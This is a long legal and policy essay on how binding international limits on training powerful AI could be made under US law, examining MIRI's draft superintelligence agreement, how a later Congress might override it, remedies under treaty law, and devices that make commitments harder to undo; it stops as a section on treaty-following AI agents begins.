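Informal commitments can be made and carried out very quickly. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and by July 1992 Bush had reported that the American withdrawal was complete. The two men had already signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons before these announcements, but it did not take effect until December 1994, more than three years after they signed it. A technical limit on AI could be useless after a delay that long.

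Officials can also revise an informal commitment without returning to the Senate, and a government that would refuse binding inspections may still agree to talk. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

A political commitment can later gain legal force at home. In 1987 the United States and six allies agreed on informal guidelines for limiting exports of missile technology. Three years later Congress passed sanctions against foreign companies that traded in the technology the guidelines covered. Congress then had a law it could repeal, although repealing it would not have breached a treaty.

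Political commitments have equally clear weaknesses. The nuclear promises of 1991 included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully complied. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Obama administration treated as a political commitment, lasted less than three years before Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving. Making the deal binding would not necessarily have kept the United States in it, since the country has left the Paris Agreement twice. But the Paris Agreement required a year's notice, which gave other governments time to prepare and the President time to reconsider.

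Informal promises seem well suited to an incident channel, because both governments benefit from being able to reach each other in a crisis. They are much less suited to a limit on training powerful AI. Each government might expect to gain by secretly exceeding the limit, so both would want inspections and a text precise enough to define a violation. A press statement is clearly not enough to provide these, though a treaty is not the only kind of agreement that could.

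### What Washington, London and Congress want

The Trump administration has mostly resisted anything more formal. Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, Stan writes. The administration had already declined to sign an international statement on AI at the Paris summit in 2025. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed another Pax Silica declaration, which commits them to favor growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The administration will discuss AI risks with a rival, as its channel with China shows, but it has not accepted an institution that could judge American companies.

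British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain would use its coming G20 presidency to seek a global AI deal, and that it could be an "honest broker" between the United States, China and the European Union. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX".

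On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the proposed deal the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. If G20 leaders simply endorsed it at a summit, it would be another political commitment. The independent checks could be a problem for the US government, because somebody would have to carry them out and the G20 works by consensus.

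Some members of Congress want a firmer agreement with China. On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Maria Cantwell of Washington State and 16 other senators wrote to Trump asking for discussions on standards for developing and testing AI, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify that both countries were complying. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes the letter as a call for a "formal agreement", without specifying a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. The summit produced the dialogue and the channel but no announced means of verification. A treaty would need 67 votes if the whole Senate voted, far more than the 17 senators behind the letter.

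Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would start with American law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes their bill to forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

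The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. That provision could pressure a President to negotiate but probably could not require it, since the President conducts diplomacy. It would be too general to approve a particular agreement, so any finished agreement would still need the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, unless the President had another legal basis for joining.

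The domestic ban would have far more legal force than any AI commitment the United States has made so far, because prosecutors could enforce it against American companies. But Congress could repeal it like any other statute, and other countries would have no right to object. If the United States later promised them the same ban in a treaty, the statute could implement that treaty, and repealing the statute would then breach it.

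## A proposed agreement to halt superintelligence, tested against American law

The United States has never made a binding promise to limit how capable AI may become, so an analysis of what Congress could do to such a promise has to start from a draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fullest one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their draft.

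If the United States adopted the agreement, a later Congress could still let an American company carry out a training run that the agreement forbids. The company would break no American law, but the United States would be in breach of the agreement, and China could respond without waiting for a court to rule.

### What the draft requires

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

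Nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation that goes into training, counted in arithmetic operations:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
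- Above 10²⁴, they may not train at all, unless the agreement's technical body makes an exception for something like medicine or self-driving cars.

The upper limit on training computation is low compared with what existing models used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using these models, but companies could not train new ones on the same scale.

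Most of the enforcement depends on chips, which are easier to find than software. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor how they were used. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onward. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party could request a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year in each country. The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because either would make the limits easier to evade.

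An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. The technical body can adjust the limits, but either country can veto a change. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change a limit alone for thirty days. Amendments to the agreement take effect as soon as the council agrees on them, with no further ratification. American senators would probably object, because the President's representative could agree to change a treaty without their consent.

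The agreement would last indefinitely. A country could leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, but first it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The draft has no article on entry into force, though several of its deadlines run from the date it takes effect. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a provision normally takes effect once every country that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. That is simple with two countries, but in a larger negotiation one slow legislature could delay the agreement for everyone.

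### "Treaty" or "agreement"

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft says its writers are "not well-versed in international law". It proposed a central agency with a 15-member council that would decide most matters by majority vote. The November version replaced that council with the two-country one and changed "treaty" to "agreement".

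One author called the new name mostly rhetorical. Another participant said political advisers had told MIRI that the word "agreement" would win support more easily but might sound easier to abandon. MIRI kept "treaty" on the book's website because it wanted to state openly what it thinks survival would require, rather than what is politically easiest.

Calling the proposal an "agreement" rather than a "treaty" makes no difference in international law, but in the United States it leaves open approval by ordinary majorities of both houses of Congress instead of two thirds of the senators. A President probably could not join alone, because the proposed limits also cover military computing, and a 1961 statute generally requires a treaty or legislation for militarily significant arms limits.

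A less noticeable but more important change is that each party "shall not develop" superintelligence in the earlier version, but "does not develop" it in the November version. Without "shall", someone could mistake the promise for a statement of policy. The clauses on duration and withdrawal still show that the agreement is meant to be binding, but negotiators would be wise to restore "shall".

### What a court could apply without a statute

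Scher and colleagues expect each country to change its own law. Article IX requires a domestic agency to police the research ban, and requires each party to enact any statutes needed to impose penalties. They cite as precedents the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol. They also suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, to collect chips if it paid the owners.

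Under the tests that American courts use, very little of the draft would be self-executing.

| Provision | Could a court apply it directly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits (Article IV) | Probably not | Each country promises to "ban and prohibit" the training, and creating a crime takes an act of Congress |
| Moving chips to monitored sites (Article V) | Probably not | The government would need money and power over private property |
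| Inspectors in data centers (Articles VII and X) | Probably not | Officials would need legal authority to enter and a procedure for warrants |
| Research ban (Articles VIII and IX) | No | The text itself calls for statutes |
| Whistleblowers' contracts (Article X) | Possibly | It declares certain contract terms "void and unenforceable" |

The whistleblower clause is the best candidate for self-execution because a judge could apply it as written. If a company sued an engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement by reporting a secret training run, the judge could use the clause to decide whether to enforce that agreement. But the Senate would quite likely declare the whole treaty non-self-executing, and then even this clause would need a statute before courts could enforce it.

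Existing law could implement part of the agreement. Scher and colleagues point to export rules that treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. A President could use these powers without waiting for Congress, but they would not cover a company that trained a model with American staff and never applied for a patent.

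Congress could not copy the draft word for word, either. Article II treats anyone who trains above the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, including any required intent, so Congress would do better to make exceeding the limits a crime in itself. The research ban also covers teaching and publishing, which raises First Amendment questions. The Supreme Court has never decided the constitutionality of a similar American rule, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

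### A later Congress changes its mind

Suppose that the Senate consents in 2028, the President ratifies the agreement, and China joins too. Congress passes an implementing statute that makes it a crime to exceed 10²⁴ operations and creates an agency to run the inspections. In 2033 a new Congress passes, and a new President signs, an act on AI development. One version of its main clause is clear:

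> Notwithstanding the Superintelligence Agreement and the Act implementing it, any company in the United States may conduct a training run of up to 10²⁷ operations.

The other is vague:

> Notwithstanding any other provision of law, the Secretary of Commerce may approve training runs that advance American leadership in artificial intelligence.

A judge would have little to decide under the clear version, which names both the agreement and the statute and cannot be read to keep the old limit. The limit had domestic force because of the 2028 statute, so the court would mainly be comparing two acts of Congress, and the later one controls. If the treaty's limit were also self-executing, the last-in-time rule would produce the same result. A prosecutor who charged the company would lose, and so would a competitor who sued to stop the run.

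Suppose instead that Congress chose the vague version, the Secretary approved a run of 10²⁶ operations, and a competitor that had kept to the limit sued. The court would look for a reading of the 2033 act that avoided a breach. Under the draft agreement, the technical body may authorize larger runs for purposes such as safety tests and medicine. A judge could therefore read the act as letting the Secretary give American approval only to those runs and to runs below the limit. The agreement would then survive, as the PLO's mission did. The judge would find this harder if the debates showed that everyone in Congress had understood the bill as permission to break the limit, as happened with Rhodesian chrome.

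Some judges might refuse to use the agreement this way if it were not self-executing. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, argued as an appeals judge in *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010) that courts should not interpret statutes to fit such treaties, because Congress has chosen not to make them domestic law. That argument is weaker here, since Congress did pass a statute to carry out the agreement. Even a judge who ignored the treaty would be reluctant to find that the vague act had repealed the 2028 statute's limit by implication.

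Punishing the company afterward would be much harder than stopping the run in advance. Courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the accused, and a company that had relied on the Secretary's written approval would have a good defense. So if nobody with standing sued in time, the vague act might work almost as well as the clear one.

### What the company could do the next day

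Under the clear act, a company could start a run of 10²⁷ operations in an American data center the next day without approval from the Chinese inspectors. Under the vague act, it could safely do no more than apply to the Secretary.

Even the clear act leaves gaps. It permits training but does not mention the cameras and seals in the data center, or any devices that slow the connections between chips, so removing them might still be a crime under the 2028 statute. The research ban would also remain in force, so the company could make an old kind of model much larger but could not lawfully work on banned training methods. If the whistleblower clause had domestic force, it would still protect an engineer who reported the run to the technical body from a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, because nothing in the 2033 act conflicts with it.

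Congress also cannot change foreign law. The company's data centers and staff abroad would still have to obey local limits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could stop sales to the United States. An American company with a data center already full of chips might not be affected for a year or two, but it would eventually need new ones.

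### When the breach begins, and how serious it is

The agreement requires each party both to refrain from training above the limit and to prohibit it. The clear act would therefore put the United States in breach on the day it took effect, even if no company trained above the limit. The vague act would do so only once the Secretary let a training run that the agreement forbids go ahead.

Either would almost certainly be a "material breach", which entitles other countries to stop performing a treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, material breaches include violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of a treaty. A limit on training is the main point of an agreement to prevent superintelligence. The United States has not joined the convention, but the World Court said in 1971 that the convention's rules on breach largely restate customary international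 law.

The other parties' options under Article 60 depend on how many countries have joined. If only the United States and China had joined, China could end the agreement or suspend all or part of it. If more countries had joined, the others could do the same by unanimous decision, and a country specially affected by the breach could suspend the agreement between itself and the United States.

A single country could also suspend its own obligations toward everyone if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, because a country that has given up a weapon gains little by suspending its duties toward the violator alone. An agreement to halt superintelligence seems to be the same kind of treaty.

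This remedy lets more countries train powerful AI. China could lawfully answer the 2033 act by suspending the limit for its own companies, but then two countries would be running training programs that the agreement was meant to prevent. China would do better to keep its own limit and suspend only other parts of the agreement, for example by refusing to admit American inspectors or share its data. The threat of full suspension is still useful before Congress votes, because lifting the limit for American companies could soon lead China to lift it for its own.

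Suspension also takes time. Article 65 requires written notice to the other parties, who normally have at least three months to object. That period can be shorter "in cases of special urgency", which China would surely claim.

### Countermeasures, and force

Other countries could also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an international obligation but are lawful because they respond to another country's breach. A countermeasure need not involve the same treaty, so China could withhold trade benefits it owed the United States under a different agreement. In 1978, France stopped a Pan Am flight from letting its passengers off in Paris, in a dispute over a change of planes in London. The United States responded by moving to suspend some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators decided that it had the right to do so.

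The UN's International Law Commission set out the main limits on countermeasures in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate and may not involve force. It must aim to bring the violator back into compliance and end once that happens. The injured country should first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

The draft adds its own procedure for complaints. Under Article XI, a country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council acts by consensus, the United States is a member, and the text does not require a member to abstain when its own conduct is in question. This is a serious flaw, because the United States could apparently veto a finding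 against itself or a challenge inspection of an American site. Under the earlier version, in which 15 members voted by majority, it could not have blocked either one alone.

Article XII avoids the veto by letting any party act on its own. A party with "credible evidence" that a country is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data center. It must publicly explain what it is targeting and stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action only afterward.

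The 2033 act would not take these rights away from China. The right to bomb is legally doubtful, though, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and generally forbids force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues argue that self-defense may have to be preemptive because superintelligence would threaten everyone, but many governments and lawyers would reject this reading of the Charter. An attack on an American data center could also start a nuclear war. Sanctions, a halt to chip supplies and sabotage are much more believable threats.

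### Hours of training, months of law

Once a company has the chips, it can pass the limit faster than any legal procedure can stop it. Scher and colleagues calculated the times below for 10²⁴ operations, assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed. The remaining training time is based on the same speed and on Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest runs by late 2025.

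| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Reaching 10²⁴ operations with the power of 100,000 H100s | About 3 hours |
| The same with 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| The same with 1,000 | 12 days |
| The same with 16, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites | 2 years |
| Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ operations with 100,000 | 58 days |
| Access to a suspected site, after the council agrees | 24 hours |
| Explaining a suspected violation | 5 days |
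| Notice before suspending a treaty, unless urgent | 3 months |
| Withdrawing from the agreement | 12 months |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous with 2025 methods, so crossing it would not necessarily mean building superintelligence. A company starting from nothing would need about two months on 100,000 chips to repeat the largest runs of 2025, or about six days on a million. Better methods would shorten this. According to research they cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, so by 2028 a run of 10²⁴ operations might match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ in 2025. Their proposed research ban is meant to slow that trend.

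However, other countries could respond before the run began. A bill has to pass both houses and be signed, and Congress debates it in public. China would probably have weeks or months of warning, and it would already have inspectors in the data centers. Repeal is one of the slowest and most visible ways for a country to cheat. A secret run on hidden chips would leave far less time to respond.

The President could end the continuing breach by withdrawing, as Presidents sometimes did after Congress overrode trade treaties. But the United States would remain bound for another twelve months and would have to disable its large clusters before it left. A Congress that wanted bigger training runs would be unlikely to choose that. These terms are meant to discourage withdrawal, and they might, but they also make open breach look like the better option.

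### Would American ratification be worth anything?

A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask why China should restrain its companies in return for a promise that Congress can set aside by majority vote. American critics worry instead that China would break its promise. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that countries cheat when their security is at stake, and that the United States would be foolish to "tie its own hands" while China used the agreement to catch up.

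The two complaints cannot both be fully right. If Congress can free American companies from the agreement's limits whenever it likes, the agreement does not constrain the United States very tightly. Doing so would breach the agreement, however, and other countries may respond.

The Chinese negotiator's complaint also applies to China. The Standing Committee of China's legislature can abrogate treaties, and no independent court would stop the leadership from ordering a secret training run. Every government can break its commitments, but the American government would at least have to break this one in public. Two earlier arms control failures had nothing to do with how American courts rank treaties and statutes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and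 ran a huge secret weapons program for years.

So it matters more whether other countries would notice a violation and how they would respond. McBride and Thierer doubt that they could notice one, arguing that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which governments and companies would refuse to give, and that advanced training is becoming cheaper. This objection is more serious than the one about Congress. The draft addresses it by monitoring chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories, but still requires developers to show inspectors their code for medium-sized training runs. It also depends on the research ban to keep small clusters from becoming dangerous, and a small team's research is much harder to detect than a data center.

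Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat. If leaders in both countries believed that superintelligence could kill their own people, they would have a reason to comply that did not depend on courts. But beliefs can change, and a Congress that passed the 2033 act would presumably have stopped believing in the danger or come to fear China more.

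The United States might still gain little by acting on that fear. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A long halt could widen or narrow that gap. But if the gap stayed small, and China responded to the act by starting its own training runs, the United States would have given up a verified limit on both countries for a short lead.

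Ratification would also help before any such vote, because the most likely violator in the United States is a company rather than Congress. Under the 2028 statute, a company that exceeded the limit would be committing a crime. To exceed it legally, the company would first have to persuade both houses and the President to change the law, or persuade enough members to override a veto, and China would see this happening.

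## Which legal forms and clauses make a commitment harder to undo

Whatever legal form a commitment takes, a later Congress can pass a law that overrides it in American courts. The forms differ in how many people must agree before the United States makes a commitment.

| Form | Votes to make it | Votes to override it in US courts | What it takes to leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (US sense) | Two thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 vote), then ratification by the President | Majorities of both houses, usually after 60 senators agree to end debate, and the President's signature; or two thirds of both houses after a veto | In practice, a notice from the President |
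| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities of both houses, usually after 60 senators agree to end debate, and the President's signature | The same | In practice, a notice from the President, though the statute behind it stays in force |
| Sole executive agreement | None; the President acts alone | The same, and an older statute may already prevail | A notice from the President |
| Political commitment | None | None needed, because any statute prevails | An announcement, or simply stopping |

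The 60-vote threshold is a Senate practice, not a constitutional rule. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass, but on most bills 60 senators must first agree to end debate, so 41 can block a bill by filibuster. The practice still stood in December 2026, though Democrats were divided over changing it (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports that President Trump wanted Republican senators to abolish it. Because 51 votes would be enough to abolish the filibuster, it is poor protection for an agreement meant to last decades.

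Budget measures need only a simple majority in the Senate. The 2025 tax bill passed that way, so its proposed override of tax treaties would probably not have needed 60 votes. A bill lifting a limit on AI training probably would need 60, because it is not mainly about federal money.

Congress normally needs the President's signature to override an agreement. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that this is 11 short of the 67 needed to defeat a veto. A President can therefore usually protect an agreement from Congress. Presidents can also usually leave an agreement without asking Congress.

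The veto protects a commitment less than it seems, because Congress can put a provision overriding the commitment in a bill the President wants. The Byrd Amendment and the ban on PLO offices both became law as parts of larger bills, and the President could have blocked either one only by vetoing the whole bill.

### Treaties have outlasted executive agreements

Julian Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), tested whether an agreement's form affects how long it lasts. He studied 7,966 US agreements made between 1982 and 2012 that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list. Only 5% of them were treaties in the American sense. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. About 20% of the agreements ended during the study, after 7.3 years on average.

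Comparing average lifetimes would have been misleading, because most of the agreements were still in force when the study stopped. Nyarko used survival analysis, a method from medical research that handles this problem by looking at the agreements still in force each year and asking how many of them end. His main model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where h(t) is the risk that an agreement which has lasted t years ends at that point, h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age, x stands for the agreement's characteristics and β for how much each one raises or lowers the risk. For treaties, β was −1.17 when the President had strong support in the Senate and −1.32 when support was weak. In any given year, then, a treaty was roughly 70% less likely to end than a comparable executive agreement.

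Nyarko controlled for the President who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country, whether government was divided, and how easily the President could get measures through the Senate. The difference remained in every version of the analysis.

He estimates that a defense agreement signed with Mexico under President Reagan in 1982, his typical case, had a 50% chance of ending by 2012 if it was an executive agreement and a 15% chance if it was a treaty. Only about 1% of defense agreements were treaties, so the 15% is a projection from the model rather than a rate observed across many such treaties.

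One explanation is that winning over two thirds of the Senate is hard, so Presidents try only when they mean to keep the promise. The gap between the two forms was wider when the President had less Senate support, though Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. He adds that the treaty could also have become the more serious promise purely by custom, like a child's "pinky promise".

### Is a long life a strong commitment?

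Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) calls this the most important variable. Most international agreements in Koremenos's data have an end date. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus cotton and other farm goods, changing the terms each time. Nyarko's method would count the end of each agreement as a failure, although the cooperation lasted a decade. Koremenos compares this to calling a treatment a failure because the patient stopped visiting the hospital once a broken limb had healed.

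Her random sample of 234 agreements from around the world includes 76 that the United States joined. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date and to deal with subjects where conditions change unpredictably. These differences could explain much of Nyarko's result even if the Senate vote had no effect.

Koremenos also argues that a permanent promise may be shallow. A government can safely accept a treaty forever if the text is vague. The United States arguably accepted deeper obligations under a series of temporary agreements on coffee exports, which required it to police a quota system, than under the permanent convention against racial discrimination.

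Her reasoning applies to AI because nobody can say what a given amount of computing power will make possible in ten years. That is a reason to prefer a fixed term with renewals over the indefinite agreement that MIRI drafted. But an end date also helps opponents, who could wait for the term to run out and block the renewal instead of having to pass an override or persuade a President to withdraw.

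Swaine (2019) points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list also doesn't record why an agreement ended. The United States or the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Swaine also doubts that foreign governments often ask for Senate approval as proof that the United States is serious. The US Senate, not the Soviet Union, insisted on the treaty form for SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty from the 1970s. Senators may simply demand a vote on agreements they expect to matter for a long time.

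Swaine also notes that an agreement can stay on the list while a party violates it, so Nyarko's data cannot show overrides. The 1880 treaty with China would have counted as surviving throughout the six years American officials enforced the Scott Act. The study is fair evidence that treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, but it does not measure how often Congress breaks either.

### The case for congressional-executive agreements

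Unlike Nyarko, Hathaway (2008) concludes in *Treaties' End* that agreements approved by both houses are more reliable than treaties. She proposes, on legal grounds, that both houses approve nearly every agreement that now goes to the Senate as a treaty.

Oona Hathaway's first reason is that one act can both approve the agreement and change American law as needed. That would avoid the problem that arose after the *Avena* judgment, when Congress never passed the separate statute. Her second reason is that a President may be able to end the international obligation by giving notice but cannot repeal the act of Congress behind it. If the act limited what AI companies could do, the limit would remain in American law until Congress removed it.

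An implementing statute for a treaty also survives withdrawal unless its own terms say otherwise, which makes that second advantage smaller. A congressional-executive agreement mainly helps by having the statute in place from the start. Congress can also use the approving act to weaken the commitment, as it did when it gave federal law priority over the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement.

Nyarko's results do little to refute her, because his study hardly tests her proposal. She recommends only agreements that Congress approves after seeing the finished text, and says general advance authorization is no substitute. But nearly all the congressional-executive agreements in use rest on advance authorization. An agreement to halt superintelligence would almost certainly need approval of the finished text.

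The numbers of votes needed for a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement are also closer than the formal rules suggest. If all senators voted, a party with 56 seats would need 11 senators from the other side to approve a treaty and four to end debate on a congressional-executive agreement. The latter would also need a House majority. Congress sometimes rules out a filibuster in advance, as it has for trade agreements, which would make a congressional-executive agreement easier still to approve.

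Neither form protects a commitment better than the other against a later statute, as Hathaway accepts. For an AI agreement, having a working statute in place on the first day seems more important than the choice of form.

### Why no Congress can bind the next

Each Congress has the same power to make laws as the one before it. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), writing that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." If Congress passed an AI statute with a clause declaring it permanent, the next Congress could repeal the whole statute, including that clause, or pass a law that contradicted it.

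The Senate could adopt a rule requiring 67 votes for any bill that broke the agreement, but 51 senators could set the rule aside. A constitutional amendment would bind later Congresses, but it needs two thirds of both houses and the approval of 38 states. If an AI agreement had that much support, Congress would be unlikely to override it soon, even without an amendment.

But Congress can tell courts how to read later laws. In the statute behind an AI agreement, it could state that no later act displaces the agreement's limits unless that act names them. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about prison sentences, the Supreme Court said that such an instruction cannot stop a later Congress from changing the law by implication. The instruction would still help a judge interpret the vague version of the imagined 2033 act, but it would not change the effect of the clear version.

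### Clauses that delay an exit

A notice period delays a President's exit from an agreement. NATO and the Paris Agreement each require one year's notice. If an AI agreement required more than four years, a presidential election would always come before the exit took effect, and the winner could take back the notice. But governments might refuse to join an agreement that bound them for that long while the technology changed. A notice period also doesn't prevent Congress from overriding the agreement.

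Congress can also forbid a President to withdraw without its approval, which removes the easiest way out, a decision by one person. Section 1250A does this for NATO, though no court has yet enforced it. Hathaway thinks Congress may even prohibit withdrawal from a congressional-executive agreement altogether, but notes that a later statute could change the prohibition.

A law barring the President from withdrawing would not have prevented the 2033 act, because Congress could repeal that law in the same act. If Congress did not, the United States would be violating the agreement while its own law still prohibited the President from leaving it.

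The Senate can attach conditions to a treaty for similar purposes. The most useful condition would delay ratification until Congress has passed the implementing statute. The Senate did this with the conventions against genocide and torture, and it would have avoided the eighteen-month gap between ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention and its implementing statute. But a treaty with this condition needs a House majority as well as two thirds of the Senate, so it may never take effect.

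A condition that forbids the President to withdraw without the Senate's consent is less certain to be binding. The previous edition of the *Restatement* said it would presumably bind a President who ratified the treaty. Hathaway thinks that view is too broad, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court barred Congress from making binding decisions by votes that bypass the President. Neither condition would stop a later Congress from passing a law that overrides the treaty.

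### Making the government pay

The government can promise to pay if a change in the law harms the other party to a contract. In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings institutions were failing, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to rescue them all. Regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset, called supervisory goodwill, toward their legally required capital.

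In 1989 Congress passed a law that sharply restricted this practice, which left many of the buyers with too little capital. Regulators seized some of them. Three institutions sued the government for breach of contract, and in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the Supreme Court ruled for them 7–2. Justice David Souter, writing for a plurality, reasoned that the contracts left Congress free to change banking law but made the government responsible for the cost if it did.

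Chae Chan Ping's lawyers made a related argument about his return certificate, but they wanted the government to let him enter the country rather than pay him. *Winstar* suggests that someone with a clear enough contract can win damages even if the new law remains in force.

The government could use the same method for an AI agreement by signing contracts with companies that moved their chips into monitored sites or built verification equipment, promising them compensation if Congress later abandoned the system. The 2033 act would still take effect, but its supporters would have to justify the damages the government would owe.

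The main weakness of using contracts to protect the commitment is that damages for a change in law go to the contractors, not to the countries the United States has let down. Congress may also decide that larger training runs are worth paying the damages. Courts are cautious about these claims, so the contract would have to state plainly that the government bears the risk of a change in law, and the officials who signed it would need authority to make that promise.

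### Pressure from other countries

Some devices work even if Congress repeals every American statute on the subject, because they depend on what other governments know and do.

Verification lets other countries check compliance for themselves, with inspectors, cameras or power meters. An override is public even without verification, but after the 2033 act inspectors could tell China whether any American company had started a larger run. If none had, China would have less reason to start one. Koremenos points out that monitoring lets countries answer each other's violations in kind even when the agreement has no formal punishment.

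But inspectors need the host country's cooperation, and Congress could cancel their right of entry in the same act that lifted the limit. Other governments would notice the loss of access but would no longer know what was happening inside the data centers.

Countries can also carry out an agreement in steps, with each side going further only after the other has done its part. For example, the United States and China could each move a tenth of their large chip clusters into monitored sites every two months. If Congress passed an override halfway through, China would still have half of its large clusters outside the monitored sites. This limits how much each country can lose by trusting the other. The steps offer less protection once the last one is complete, unless each side still has something to withhold, such as regular shipments of chips.

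An automatic response goes further, because it takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. The UN Security Council used this design when it lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015 as part of the nuclear deal. If a party to the deal reported serious violations, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions the following month, although Russia and China refused to recognize this.

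The parties could provide that sales of advanced chips to any country stop once its law allows training above the limit, and resume only if the other parties agree. This clause would get around the veto that MIRI's draft apparently gives the United States over findings against it. Unlike the Byrd Amendment, a law allowing such training would then carry an automatic penalty, which members of Congress would know before they voted.

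The design still relies on governments being willing to carry it out. The Dutch and Taiwanese legislatures, like Congress, cannot bind their successors. Taiwan also depends on American military support, so it might suspend its own trigger if Washington insisted. Even without an automatic clause, a material breach would let other parties suspend the agreement, but the clause makes a response more likely because no leader has to decide when to confront the United States.

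### AI agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments build treaty limits into the AI agents they use. An agent of this kind would carry out its government's instructions unless they would violate a particular treaty. The article describes how a model that reasons in writing could do this:

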